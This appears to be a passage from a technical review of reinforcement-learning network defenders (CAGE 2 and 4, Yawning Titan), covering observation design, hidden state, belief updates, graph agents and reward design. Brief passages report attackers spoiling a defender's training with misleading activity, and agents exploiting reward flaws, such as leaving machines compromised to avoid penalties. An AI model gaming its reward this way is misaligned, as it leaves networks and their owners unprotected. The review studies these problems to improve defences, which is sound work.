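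Normal operation of the tanks also produces packets, so the counts are ambiguous, as real measurements are. Even so, Le and Stadler's better defender, which keeps a running estimate of the hidden state, performed close to one computed on the assumption that the defender could see everything, for three types of attack. They say the model is valid only for this network, configuration and set of attacks, so another organisation would have to repeat the measurements. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a platform, CSLE, that supports a similar procedure, using metrics such as alert counts from an emulated network to set up the simulated problem.

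Agreement between a simulator and an emulator is limited evidence that a real defender could see what the agent sees. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* reports that CybORG's developers used an emulator to confirm that its actions, observations and state changes were consistent with the simulator's. Yet according to *FOE-Dreamer*, the original CybORG report found that policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator. Differences in observations are only one possible cause of those failures. Even a perfect match would show only that the two programs produce the same observation, not that a monitoring tool could produce it.

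### Attackers who influence the alerts

Anyone who can influence what a defender observes can influence what it does. Molina-Markham and colleagues consider direct changes to the logs a less realistic threat, because encryption and similar protections can prevent them. They worry more about an attacker who generates ordinary-looking activity from machines the attacker already controls. The monitoring tools record that activity accurately, but the overall pattern still misleads the defender.

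The developers of FARLAND, a cyber gym, tested a defender on a network of ten machines. The defender observed counts of events such as file transfers, web requests and failed connections, and it could isolate a machine or move it into a fake network. Against an attacker who followed known techniques, the defender in the best configuration learned to let the attacker steal worthless data from the fake network. When the developers kept that configuration but let the attacker add actions that resembled those of normal users, the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real data most of the time.

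The demonstration is narrow, using a single learning algorithm and a small network. The misleading activity was present during training, so the experiment shows that an attacker can spoil a defender's learning, not that an attacker can fool a defender that has already learned well. The researchers outlined a systematic method for choosing misleading activity but left a full investigation for later.

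Isolating machines on weak evidence creates a related risk, because an attacker who can trigger false alerts can get the defender to take healthy machines offline. Hard limits on disruptive actions would contain the damage, and Molina-Markham and colleagues propose formal checks that stop a defender from making changes that break a network's traffic rules. Looking for such weaknesses no longer takes much human effort. Masukawa and colleagues report that in a separate 2026 study, agents built on small language models on their own found and exploited blind spots in state-of-the-art trained defenders.

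## Hidden state and memory

Even a perfect detector reports only what has just happened, so two different situations can produce the same observation vector, which researchers call aliasing. A policy that receives only the current vector must treat both situations alike, so it cannot act correctly in both if they require different actions.

CAGE 2 can produce an example in the defender's first two turns. Suppose the best opening is to put one decoy on the server Ent0 and another on Ent2, in either order. Before the first turn, all 52 bits of the defender's observation are 0. The defender puts a decoy on Ent0, and the attacker uses its turn to discover the hosts in the user subnet. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, built a formal model of the task from its documentation, its source code and their own experiments. In that model,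 neither action changes the defender's observation, so the second observation is also 52 zeros.

A policy that always picks the same action for the same vector will now place the same decoy on Ent0 again, which achieves nothing. Choosing at random helps only partly. If the policy picks Ent0 with probability p and Ent2 with probability 1 − p, it covers both servers in two turns with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. An agent whose input recorded the first decoy could cover both every time.

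### Missing history in the CAGE 2 vector

If the observation has no field for decoys, a host with a decoy looks the same as a host without one until the attacker touches the decoy. Touching it raises an alert in the next step, as Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues explain in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025). Restoring a host also deletes its decoys, so a quiet host may have lost protection it had a few turns earlier.

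Past scans also matter because, in Le and Stadler's model, the attacker chooses which service to exploit from those it saw when it scanned the host. A decoy placed after the scan therefore cannot fool the attacker until the next scan. The observation vector shows a scan for only one step. The model gives different symbols to a host that the attacker has never scanned and a scanned host that is now quiet, but in the simulator's developer guide, the only bit pattern that fits either host is 0000.

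A missed exploit causes more serious confusion. When the intrusion detection system fails to notice one, the model labels the host "scanned", the same as a host that was only scanned, even though only the exploited host needs cleaning. The two may look alike because the wrapper infers the type of activity from port usage, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024). Memory helps because the attacker has to scan a host before exploiting it, so a second "scan" on the same host is more suspicious than the first. Even with memory, the agent can only estimate whether it has missed an exploit, whereas it can keep an exact record of its own decoys.

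Hicks and colleagues advise designers to make the observation as close to Markov as realistic monitoring allows, but many studies do not attempt this. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers and found 20 that clearly treated a partially observable task as fully observable without addressing the mismatch. Another 20 had a milder form of the problem, bringing the total to 60.6% of the papers. Eight of the 40 acknowledged the problem but did not solve it. The review covers all of cybersecurity, and only seven of its papers concern autonomous network defence, so the figure may not hold for that field alone.

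### Adding to the input

In the simplest case, the designer causes aliasing by merging features. McFadden and colleagues tested this with an agent that builds test inputs for deliberately vulnerable web applications. In the original design, one feature stood for several different page elements, so different partly built inputs could look identical to the agent. Giving each element its own feature lengthened the observation vector from 47 entries to 53. Over 20 runs, the share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%.

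McFadden and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 59.4–90.9% for the original and 76.7–94.0% for the new version. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the difference at 10 percentage points, give or take 18, so chance could explain it. The change is still worth making because six extra inputs add almost no overhead, but it works only when the simulator or sensor already makes the distinction that the vector leaves out.

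History fields add facts from earlier steps to the observation. In CAGE 2, adding two flags per host, one for "scanned before" and one for "decoy in place", would lengthen the vector from 52 entries to 78. MiniCAGE includes scan and decoy fields for this purpose. Most of the work is in writing and checking the rules that update the fields. For instance, the decoy flag must return to 0 when the defender restores the host, or the vector will still show a decoy that no longer exists.

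Stacking avoids such rules by giving the agent its last few observations together. Four CAGE 2 vectors make 208 inputs. These observations alone would not solve the decoy problem, because none of them records a decoy. The stack would also have to include the agent's actions, and adding a 145-input one-hot code for each of the four steps brings the total to 788. It would still miss a decoy placed five turns ago, and a stack long enough for a 100-step episode would need 19,700 inputs. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes stacking as practical only for fairly small observations and short histories.

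A recurrent network instead carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation. Training determines what this memory keeps, so the designer does not have to decide in advance. *FOE-Dreamer* uses one recurrent network to track the situation and another to summarise the attacker's recent behaviour. However, recurrent networks are harder to train. They also have no explicit measure of uncertainty. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, this is why they typically do not plan actions to gather information. In CAGE 2, an agent with a recurrent network could therefore use Analyse too little.

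### Experiments with memory

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) compares several of these remedies for a simulated attacker. Each observation contains only the result of the last action, so a fact such as a host's operating system disappears one step after the agent discovers it. The simulator generates a new network of five to eight hosts for every episode, and the agent must gain full control of two of them. All the agents used PPO. One had no memory, and the others had history fields, stacking, an LSTM (a recurrent network), or a transformer, which can look back selectively over earlier steps. Simon and colleagues tuned each method over 250 trials, then trained it five times for 5 million steps each.

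The history fields held the largest value seen so far in the episode for each entry in the observation, and the agent received them alongside the latest observation. This agent earned the most reward and settled on a strategy after about 1 million training steps, compared with 2 million for the transformer and 4 million for the rest. It scanned hosts and then chose actions that matched what it had found. The transformer agent finished an episode in a similar number of steps but hardly scanned at all, and tried one exploit after another. The LSTM agent needed almost twice as many steps.

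This is good evidence that a designer should try simple history fields before a complicated network, but the task suited those fields unusually well. Nobody undoes the attacker's progress in this simulator, and a host's software never changes during an episode, so a fact once discovered stays true. A defender's hosts can be infected, cleaned and infected again, and a record that keeps the largest value seen would still list a host as infected after it was cleaned. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that handwritten history may fail on changing networks. Their record also leaves some aliasing, because a zero can mean either that a service is absent or that the agent has never looked for it. A separate "already scanned" flag would distinguish the two cases.

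For defenders, the most direct evidence comes from CAGE 4, where the automatic Monitor action reports only new events. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh and colleagues stored each alert until a recovery action dealt with it, which avoids the problem of a record that never clears. They then added two more kinds of information and measured the effect of each addition:

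| Addition to the observation | Reported gain in reward |
|---|---|
| Stored alerts | 12% |
| Malicious files found by analysing a host | a further 42% |
| Attackers' contacts with decoys | a further 11% |

CAGE 4 rewards are penalties, so a gain means a smaller loss. The three additions together cut losses by about 55% if each percentage is relative to the design before it, or by 65% if all three are relative to the original design.

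The largest gain came from adding information about malicious files, which the standard vector left out and memory alone would not have supplied. But Singh and colleagues tested the additions in only one order, and stored alerts might help an agent more if it can also see which hosts contain malware. The 12% therefore applies to this baseline and is not a general estimate of the value of memory.

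### A belief about one host

History fields can record what the agent observed, but not how likely an unobserved intrusion is. A belief state includes that likelihood because it assigns a probability to every possible state, given all the observations and actions so far. In a POMDP, the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing the best action, so an agent that acts on a correct belief needs no other memory.

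After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(s') = C \; O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each possible new state, O weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and C scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a host has a 5% chance of being compromised. In each step, a clean host has a 1% chance of becoming compromised, and a compromised host stays that way unless the defender acts. The detector raises an alert in 50% of steps on a compromised host and in 2% of steps on a clean one. The defender waits one step and receives an alert.

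1. Before taking the alert into account, the chance of compromise rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595.
2. The chance that the host is compromised and raises an alert is 0.5 × 0.0595 = 0.02975. The chance that it is clean and raises one is 0.02 × 0.9405 = 0.01881.
3. The new belief is 0.02975 / (0.02975 + 0.01881), or about 61%.

With no alert, the defender's belief that the host was compromised would have fallen to about 3%. If the defender had started out certain that the host was clean, the same alert would have raised that belief to only 20%, rather than 61%. A policy that receives only the alert cannot distinguish these two cases, although the right response may differ.

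A second alert in the next step would raise the belief from 61% to 98%. This assumes that the two alerts are independent given the host's true condition. If one software update triggered both, the calculation would count the same evidence twice and make the defender far too confident.

### Deciding when to stop

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) presents a defence task in which the defender's whole belief about the hidden state is one number, the probability that an intrusion is under way. An intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each step. The defender observes the numbers of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, then chooses either "continue", which keeps the service running, or "stop", which takes a defensive measure.

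In the version with a single stop, continuing earns 1 point per step before an intrusion and loses 9 points per step during one. Stopping an intrusion earns a bonus. Stopping too early earns nothing and gives up the points that the service would have earned later. Hammar and Stadler prove that at least one optimal policy is to stop when the probability of an intrusion reaches a fixed threshold α* and continue otherwise. With a threshold of 50%, for example, a defender would stop at a probability of 61% but not at 20%. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) contains an earlier version of this threshold result.

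The full task allows up to three stops in a fixed order. The first revokes user certificates, the second blocks addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged, and the third closes the gateway to all outside traffic. Each stop has its own threshold, and a later stop never has a lower threshold than an earlier one. This result needs an extra condition, roughly that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. The learning algorithm then only has to find these three thresholds. It runs one episode with slightly altered thresholds and another with the opposite alterations, then moves the thresholds towards whichever set did better.

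The accuracy of the belief depends on the observation model. Hammar and Stadler estimated theirs from 21,000 intervals of 30 seconds on an emulated network, and the counts produced by their stealthiest attacker mostly overlapped with those from normal operation. Against such an attacker, each observation changes the belief only slightly, so even the best threshold policy may respond late. The design is still in use. In an example from *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026), a password-guessing attack produces one severe alert, nine warnings and four login events. The program uses these counts to update the belief, and the policy receives the belief instead of the counts.

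### Beliefs about a whole network

The stopping model keeps the belief small by leaving out the intruder's location. The defender decides when to act, but not which host to act on. CAGE 2 requires both decisions. Le and Stadler estimate that their model of it has around 10³⁹ states, too many for any computer to store a probability for each.

A particle filter approximates the belief with a collection of possible states, called particles. After each step, the program picks a particle at random, runs the defender's last action on it in the simulator, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until the collection is full again. Over time, states that fit the observations well make up most of the collection. The program then draws one particle at random and gives it to a PPO policy as if it were the true state. This keeps the input small,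 but the policy receives only one possible state and no indication of how much the particles differ.

Le and Stadler compared the method with CARDIFF, the top entry on the CAGE 2 leaderboard. Over 100 steps against the Meander attacker, the method averaged −11.56, compared with CARDIFF's published −16.6. Against B-line, the scores were much closer, at −12.82 for the method and −13.76 for CARDIFF. The two methods differ in more than their use of beliefs, so the comparison does not show how much the particle filter contributed. A few history fields would also provide some of the filter's information with less computation. In this model, decoys depend only on the defender's own actions, so they are the same in every particle and can be read from the action history.

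The filter also needs a simulator that matches the network and includes the attacker's strategy. Le and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker. A defender on a working network would have to estimate both the network model and the attacker's strategy, and errors in either would make its beliefs wrong.

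## Networks whose size and layout change

The CAGE 2 defenders described so far met the same 13 hosts in every episode. Real organisations add laptops, retire servers and move machines between subnets all the time. With a flat vector, a new host changes the input length and the program fails. Reordering the hosts is more dangerous because the program keeps running.

Suppose an agent defends a network of one server and two laptops, and observes one bit per host that is 1 when the host shows signs of an intruder. During training, the server's bit always comes first. The agent learns to give waiting a score of 2, restoring an infected machine in position 1 a score of 3, and restoring one in position 2 or 3 a score of 1. Because it picks the action with the highest score, it restores the server when an intruder there produces 100, but waits when an intruder on a laptop produces 010 or 001.

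If someone rebuilds the inventory and the server swaps places with the second laptop, an intruder on the server produces 001, so the agent waits. An intruder on that laptop, now first, produces 100, so the agent interrupts the laptop's user. Both decisions are now wrong, even though the network and the attack haven't changed.

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Beyond CAGE*. They tested six PPO-based defenders they had entered in the CAGE 2 contest, without retraining, on three altered networks that still had 13 hosts. One alteration swapped four user machines, another swapped two enterprise servers, and the third opened extra paths from user machines to enterprise servers. The total score of their best defender, which placed second in the contest, fell from −57 on the original network to −166 with the user machines swapped and −172 with the servers swapped. Across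 all six defenders, the swaps increased losses by 30% to 213%. The extra paths increased losses by at most 43%, and one defender improved slightly.

The swapped networks differed from the original only in their labelling. Wolk and colleagues trained no specialists on them because they expected a specialist to score about as well as the original agents had on the original network. That seems right. A defender that only restores hosts and one that does nothing both scored within a few percent of their old results, so the task had not become harder. Extra paths were the least harmful change, and Wolk and colleagues consider them more likely in practice than swapped labels, since defenders usually know which machine is which.

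### Padding and summaries

Padding keeps the flat vector but reserves room for growth. The designer chooses a maximum, say 20 hosts, and fills unused slots with zeros. A second list of ones and zeros, called a mask, marks the slots that hold real hosts, because otherwise a zero could mean either an empty slot or a healthy machine. Another mask sets the probability of any action on an empty slot to zero. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking all actions that are impossible at a given moment, since trying them wastes training time.

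The CAGE 4 vector already reserves slots in this way. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025), each subnet has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, so 16 slots per subnet are always enough.

Padding is easy to program, but it fails as soon as the network outgrows the maximum. Even below the maximum, some slots may be untrained. If no training network had more than 13 hosts, the weights for slots 14 to 20 keep their random starting values. Padding also leaves the ordering problem in place, so what the agent learns about slot 3 doesn't carry over to slot 4. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) argue that padding is unlikely to work because a flat neural network might need an impractical amount of experience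 to learn what each position can mean, but they did not test a padded agent.

A designer can instead replace the list of hosts with a fixed set of summary figures, such as the share of compromised machines in each subnet, so that the number and order of hosts no longer matter. Wolk and colleagues cite a study in which agents that observed such percentages, sorted into bins, handled new networks much better than agents that observed bit vectors. However, the agent cannot tell from these figures which host to restore. If one host in a subnet of ten is compromised, the agent observes 0.1 whichever host it is. Nyberg and colleagues criticise two earlier defenders on these grounds. A separate rule can choose the target after the agent has chosen the type of action, but the rule then makes part of the decision that the agent was supposed to learn.

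The summary can also be learned. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) uses graph layers, explained below, to compress a network segment into a fixed-length vector, and pairs that vector with a short, fixed list of actions. One trained agent could then defend several CAGE 4 segments of different sizes and layouts.

### The same rule for every host

Another approach is to describe each host separately and apply the same calculation to all of them. Suppose hosts A, B and C have 3, 0 and 6 alerts, and the agent gives each host i a priority score

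$$s_i = 2x_i + \bar{x}$$

where x is the host's alert count and x̄ is the average across the network. The average is 3, so the scores are 9, 3 and 15. If the hosts arrive in the order C, B, A, the inputs are 6, 0 and 3 and the scores are 15, 3 and 9. Each host keeps its own score.

This property is called permutation equivariance. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, so f(Px) = P f(x) for every reordering P. The average alone is permutation invariant, meaning that it is the same in any order. The formula also accepts a fourth host without new weights. A host D with 3 alerts would leave the average at 3 and receive a score of 9.

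An average is safer here than a sum. Neither depends on the order of its inputs, but a sum grows with the network. King and colleagues avoided summing because it can cause problems on networks much larger than those in training.

With equivariance, two hosts with identical inputs always get identical scores. An agent can no longer recognise the server by its position, so the designer has to add a field that identifies the server. King and colleagues added flags for servers, user machines and the critical operational server. In *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Nyberg and Johnson left decoys out of CAGE 2. Whether a decoy works depends on the host's operating system and open ports, which an agent can no longer infer from the host's position.

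Real agents replace the simple average with attention, the mechanism used in transformers. A shared layer turns each host's fields into a list of numbers called an embedding. For each host, the agent then takes a weighted average of all the hosts' embeddings, with larger weights for the hosts it has learned to treat as relevant to that one. Relevance scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. This lets the agent take all the other hosts into account when it assesses any one of them. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of hosts, from 169 for 13 hosts to a million for 1,000.

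Symes Thompson and colleagues compared a transformer with a flat neural network in Yawning Titan. Both agents observed each node's vulnerability and compromise status but not the connections between nodes, and both could restore a node or reduce its vulnerability. Some agents trained on one fixed network, and others trained on a new random network in every episode. Each combination of agent, training mode and network size had three training runs.

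The flat agents did nearly as well as the transformers on a fixed network. When the network kept changing, the transformers still learned well but the flat agents struggled, even though the network's size stayed the same. Training on varied networks was therefore not enough to make the flat encoding work well. The two kinds of agent used different, untuned learning rates, so the small gap on fixed networks means little, but the gap on changing networks was much larger.

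The transformers trained on changing networks then faced 1,000 new random networks of each size, without retraining. The reward at each step was the share of nodes not compromised, so the published averages convert into the number of compromised nodes at a typical moment:

| Training size | Tested on 10 nodes | Tested on 20 nodes | Tested on 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
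| 20 nodes | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| 40 nodes | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The test networks were unseen in training, and each agent is compared with one trained on networks of the test size. Most of the losses are tiny. The largest is a drop in reward from 97.6 to 95.5 out of 100, which looks small but means almost twice as many compromised nodes. Oddly, the agent trained on 10 nodes did better on 40 nodes than the agent trained on 20, though this may be an accident of training, since each row reports a single agent. A good average can also hide a very bad episode. The agent trained on 40 nodes scored only 16 in its worst episode on a 10-node network.

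The task probably makes transfer easy. The attacker picks targets at random, and a defender that restores compromised nodes and hardens the rest doesn't need to know much about the layout. Symes Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs checking in more complex simulators.

### Action lists that grow with the network

An agent that can read observations of any length still can't act on new hosts if its list of actions has a fixed length. CAGE 2 has 11 actions per host, so a fourteenth host would raise the total from 145 to 156. With 64 units before the output, a flat neural network needs 9,280 weights to score the original 145 actions and has no weights for the 11 new ones. A network that applies the same 11 scoring rules to every host's 64-number embedding needs 704 weights, however many hosts there are. King and colleagues score actions this way. For actions that involve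 two places, such as blocking traffic between subnets, they combine the two embeddings before scoring.

The choice can also be split in two. Nyberg and Johnson's agents that use only local information first pick a host and then pick a command suited to that host:

$$\pi(\text{host}, \text{command}) = \pi_1(\text{host}) \; \pi_2(\text{command} \mid \text{host})$$

Symes Thompson and colleagues let their agent choose the node and the type of action independently, which is simpler to learn but less precise. If node A needs restoring and node B needs hardening, and the agent gives each node and each action a probability of one half, it will restore B or harden A half the time.

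### Passing messages along a graph

A graph network uses information about which machines can reach each other, which attention over a plain list of hosts ignores. In each round, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours, using the same learned weights at every node. The network averages the neighbours' features, or combines them in another way that ignores order, so it is equivariant, meaning that reordering the hosts reorders the outputs in the same way.

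Suppose three hosts form a line, A–B–C, and only A has an alert, so they start with 1, 0 and 0. In each round, a host keeps half its value and adds half the average of its neighbours' values. After one round the values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and no information has reached C. After two rounds they are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. After many rounds all three approach 0.25, and the agent can't tell where the alert was, a problem called over-smoothing. The number of rounds has to be large enough for information to reach distant hosts but small enough to keep the hosts distinguishable. Learned weights make the real calculation more complicated, but the trade-off remains.

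King and colleagues trained such agents on a single random Yawning Titan network and tested them on 50 new ones of the same size. A perfect score was 1. On 40 nodes, their agent with an added summary of the whole network scored 0.996, and a flat agent scored 0.17. On 10 nodes, the scores were 0.82 and 0.25, and a version without the summary scored 0.27. A specialist trained on the test networks could hardly have beaten 0.996, but on 20 nodes the best agent scored 0.56. Because the study included no specialists, it is unclear how much of that shortfall came from the change of network.

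In CAGE 2, flexibility lowered scores only slightly on the network used for training. The agent with the summary scored −60.14, compared with −57.30 for a graph agent that read the hosts in a fixed order and −54.57 for the contest winner. King and colleagues then shuffled every host's index. The flexible agents' scores changed by less than 2%, while the fixed-order agent's score fell to −1,950.72, about as bad as acting at random. The drop shows how much an agent can depend on host order, but the test used the same network with its hosts reordered. Equivariance guarantees that shuffling makes no difference, so the flexible agents' results mainly confirm that their code works.

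Changing the number of hosts is a harder test. Adding or removing one host usually made little difference, although the agent without a summary did worse when an enterprise server was removed. Both agents had trouble after eight user machines were added. More machines give the attacker more targets, so even a specialist might have done worse, but there was again no specialist for comparison. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) notes that studies of transfer differ in whether they report a numerical gap and whether they change only one thing at a time.

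Nyberg and Johnson compared graph agents with specialists on seven versions of the CAGE 2 network, which had 10 to 16 nodes, apparently including routers. The graph agents trained only on the 13-node version, while the specialists were flat agents, one trained on each version. The best graph agent scored −113, the specialists −78 and untrained agents −2,104, with scores summed over attackers and episode lengths and averaged over the seven networks. The graph agent therefore lost about 45% more than the specialists but about 95% less than the untrained agents.

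Six of the seven networks were unseen, but all seven were either the original network or cut-down versions of it. The best of six graph designs scored −113. The others scored between −136 and −270, so a designer who had to choose one in advance might get a worse score. Scores also varied a lot. On the full network, the specialist avoided every penalty in 49% of episodes, compared with 17% for the best graph agent, but on the 11-node network one graph agent did so in 50% of episodes and the specialist in none.

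Each graph agent took about 40 minutes to train and each flat agent about four. Seven specialists therefore took less time than one graph agent, and the graph agent saves training time only if the network will have more than ten layouts. Its stronger advantage is that it can keep working in the minutes or days after an unplanned change. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) likewise reports that its graph-based agent needed three to ten times as much training to match other leading agents.

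In 2026, Nyberg and colleagues tested the approach outside the simulator, on 37 virtual machines. Their agents observed a graph built from the network's inventory and alerts. The graph could change size during an episode because machines that the agent shut down disappeared from it. Before each episode, the researchers also removed machines at random from a set of three. Over 134 episodes, these removals had no significant effect on any defender's results. However, none of the three machines was a target for the more focused of the two attackers. Each defender also played only about 30 episodes, under several different conditions, so a moderate loss in performance could have gone unnoticed. Nobody has yet shown what happens on real machines when the network gains a server that the attacker wants.

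## Writing a reward for the defender

The observation limits which situations a defender can tell apart, and the reward determines which of them are worth acting on. A flaw in the reward is harder to notice than a flaw in the observation, because the agent's score rises as it learns to exploit the flaw.

Hicks and colleagues advise designers to write down the defensive goal first and to justify the reward in terms of that goal. The designer then has to decide which outcomes to score, whether to attach points to states, events or actions, how large each penalty should be, and how far ahead the agent should look.

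### States, events and actions

A reward function can penalize a state at every step while it lasts, or penalize an event once. Suppose an intruder holds a server for 20 steps. A penalty of 1 point per step adds up to 20 points, so the defender gains by evicting the intruder early. A single 5-point penalty for losing the server is the same whether the intruder stays for one step or 20, so it gives the defender a reason to prevent the break-in but no direct reason to evict the intruder afterwards.

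A designer can fix this by rewarding the clean-up. In the ransomware scenario of *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator that scores changes of state, the defender gains 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. If the machine has probability p of being compromised, isolating it yields 5p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 2/7. Leaving aside later effects and the separate penalty for acting, the defender therefore does best by isolating any machine with more than about a 29% chance of being compromised, a threshold that a designer would be unlikely to pick if asked directly.

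Rewarding clean-up could also teach the defender to let the attacker back in. If isolated machines return to service, each new infection is another chance to earn 5 points. Whether the defender gains overall depends on how many points it loses for the infection.

The same simulator has scenarios with industrial controllers, where the defender loses 10,000 points if one is physically destroyed. If the penalty for wrongly isolating a machine were still 2 points there, isolation would be worthwhile whenever it cut the chance of destruction by more than 0.02 percentage points. The defender would then isolate machines on almost no evidence, though a designer may want that much caution around dangerous machinery.

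An action penalty applies whenever the agent chooses the action, whatever the result. It usually represents a side effect that the reward doesn't otherwise measure. For example, CAGE 2 has a fixed penalty for restoring a host, and Sandoval and colleagues describe this penalty as simulating the disruption to a working system.

### The CAGE 2 reward

CAGE 2 uses all three kinds of charge. Kiely and colleagues give the defender's reward at each step as

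$$r = -0.1(h - 1) - s - b - 10i$$

Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers, respectively, on which red has root access. The value of b is 1 if blue restores a machine and 0 otherwise, and i is 1 if red disrupts the operational server, an action called Impact. The formula subtracts 1 from h to leave out red's permanent starting machine.

Suppose red has root access on three user machines, including its permanent starting machine, and on one enterprise server, and blue restores some other machine. The penalties are 0.2 for the user machines, 1 for the server and 1 for the restore, so the reward is −2.2. If red also disrupts the operational server in that step, the reward is −12.2. Blue gets a perfect score of 0 only if red never gains root access beyond its starting machine and blue never uses Restore.

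The reward formula of Kiely and colleagues counts only root access, though many descriptions of it refer to "compromised" or "breached" machines. An intruder with ordinary access brings no penalty, and blue can evict it with Remove, which also has no penalty. Once red has root access, which normally takes one more step, blue has to use Restore, which does carry a penalty.

This reward does not penalise decoys either. Some exploits give red root access immediately, which leaves no time for Remove, but *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, 2025) found that decoys block up to 94% of these. The defence with the smallest penalty is therefore to place decoys in advance, use Remove quickly and keep Restore as a last resort. That is sensible, although killing processes and running fake services would also have some drawbacks on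 a real network.

### What a restore is worth

Multiplying every number in a reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. The ratios between the numbers determine the policy, and they work as exchange rates:

| Outcome in CAGE 2 | Points lost | Equivalent steps of root access on one user machine |
|---|---|---|
| Red has root access on a user machine for one step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Red has root access on a server for one step | 1 | 10 |
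| Blue restores any machine | 1 | 10 |
| Red disrupts the operational server once | 10 | 100 |

If an infection cannot spread, restoring a user machine increases the total reward only if it prevents more than ten steps of root access. Restoring a server makes up for its penalty after one step and gains 1 point for every further step without the intruder. A defender that ignores an infected laptop for nine steps is therefore acting correctly under this reward. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* warns more generally that an agent may leave a machine compromised to avoid downtime, and so put data at risk.

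Red can also return to a restored host. The host keeps the status "scanned", so red needs only one step to exploit it again and another to regain root access. If red returns immediately and blue does nothing more, a restore prevents about two steps of root access. Blue then avoids losing 2 points on a server or 0.2 on a user machine, but the penalty for restoring is 1 point in both cases. The restore is worth more if blue detects the new exploit and uses Remove, which has no penalty, before red regains root access.

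Spread changes the calculation because an infected laptop can be a route to something more valuable. A restore then pays when

$$0.1\,n + \Delta p \, L > 1$$

where n is the number of steps for which it keeps red off the machine, Δp is how much it lowers the chance of further damage, and L is the number of points that damage would cost. If a restore keeps red away for five steps, the first term is 0.5 and the second has to supply more than 0.5. When the further damage is one disruption of the operational server, worth 10 points, lowering its probability by more than 5 percentage points is enough. When it is three disruptions, 1.7 points are enough.

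Δp is the difference between two risks, so it can be small even when both are large. Red always has its starting machine, and it may also control a second laptop that reaches the same servers. In that case, restoring the first laptop barely lowers the risk. The value of a restore therefore depends on the network and the attacker as well as the reward, so a designer cannot work out the best policy from the formula alone.

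The relative sizes of some rewards are hard to justify. Hicks and colleagues warn that rewards can make very different situations equivalent, such as restoring a user host and restoring an operational server. CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for either, although only the operational server is essential to the factory.

### Horizon and discount

The discount factor γ changes these trade-offs because the penalty for a restore comes immediately and the benefit comes later. At γ = 0.99, ten steps of root access on a user machine lose the defender a discounted total of 0.96 points, slightly less than a restore does, and eleven steps lose 1.05. At γ = 0.9, even an infection that lasted forever would lose only 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 point, so restoring a user machine would never increase the agent's return unless the infection could spread.

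*Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues) tried discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 in CAGE 4 and found that 0.99 worked best. A restore takes five steps in CAGE 4, and a benefit five steps away has 8% of its full weight at γ = 0.6, 59% at 0.9 and 95% at 0.99. An agent with a low discount factor therefore has little reason to start a restore.

Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent maximises a different quantity from the score researchers report. CAGE scores are undiscounted sums of rewards, but at the start of an episode, discounting reduces the weight of the last step's reward to 37% in a 100-step game and to less than 1% in a 500-step game.

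Episode length also matters, because an episode can end before a late restore produces a net benefit. The CAGE 2 contest used episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, so the last ten steps are a third of the shortest episode and a tenth of the longest. Some attackers, as Hicks and colleagues point out, gain access months or years before they use it, so a short episode makes them look harmless.

A discount factor also has no practical meaning until the designer says how long a step lasts. At 0.99, the weight of a reward halves every 69 steps, which is just over an hour if a step lasts a minute, but just over a minute if it lasts a second.

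### Yawning Titan's prices

The reward published with Yawning Titan puts very different prices on similar actions. Bates and colleagues list its main values, and note that the full function has further terms and exceptions. Because doing nothing earns half a point, the real cost of an action is the difference between its points and that half point:

| Action in Yawning Titan | Points | Cost compared with doing nothing |
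|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 | 0 |
| Scan the network | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore a node | −1 | 1.5 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 | 8.5 |
| Isolate a node | −10 | 10.5 |

When more than 30% of the nodes are compromised, the defender also loses 1 point per compromised node at each step. In a network of 50 nodes, 15 can be compromised without this penalty, but a sixteenth makes the defender lose 16 points per step.

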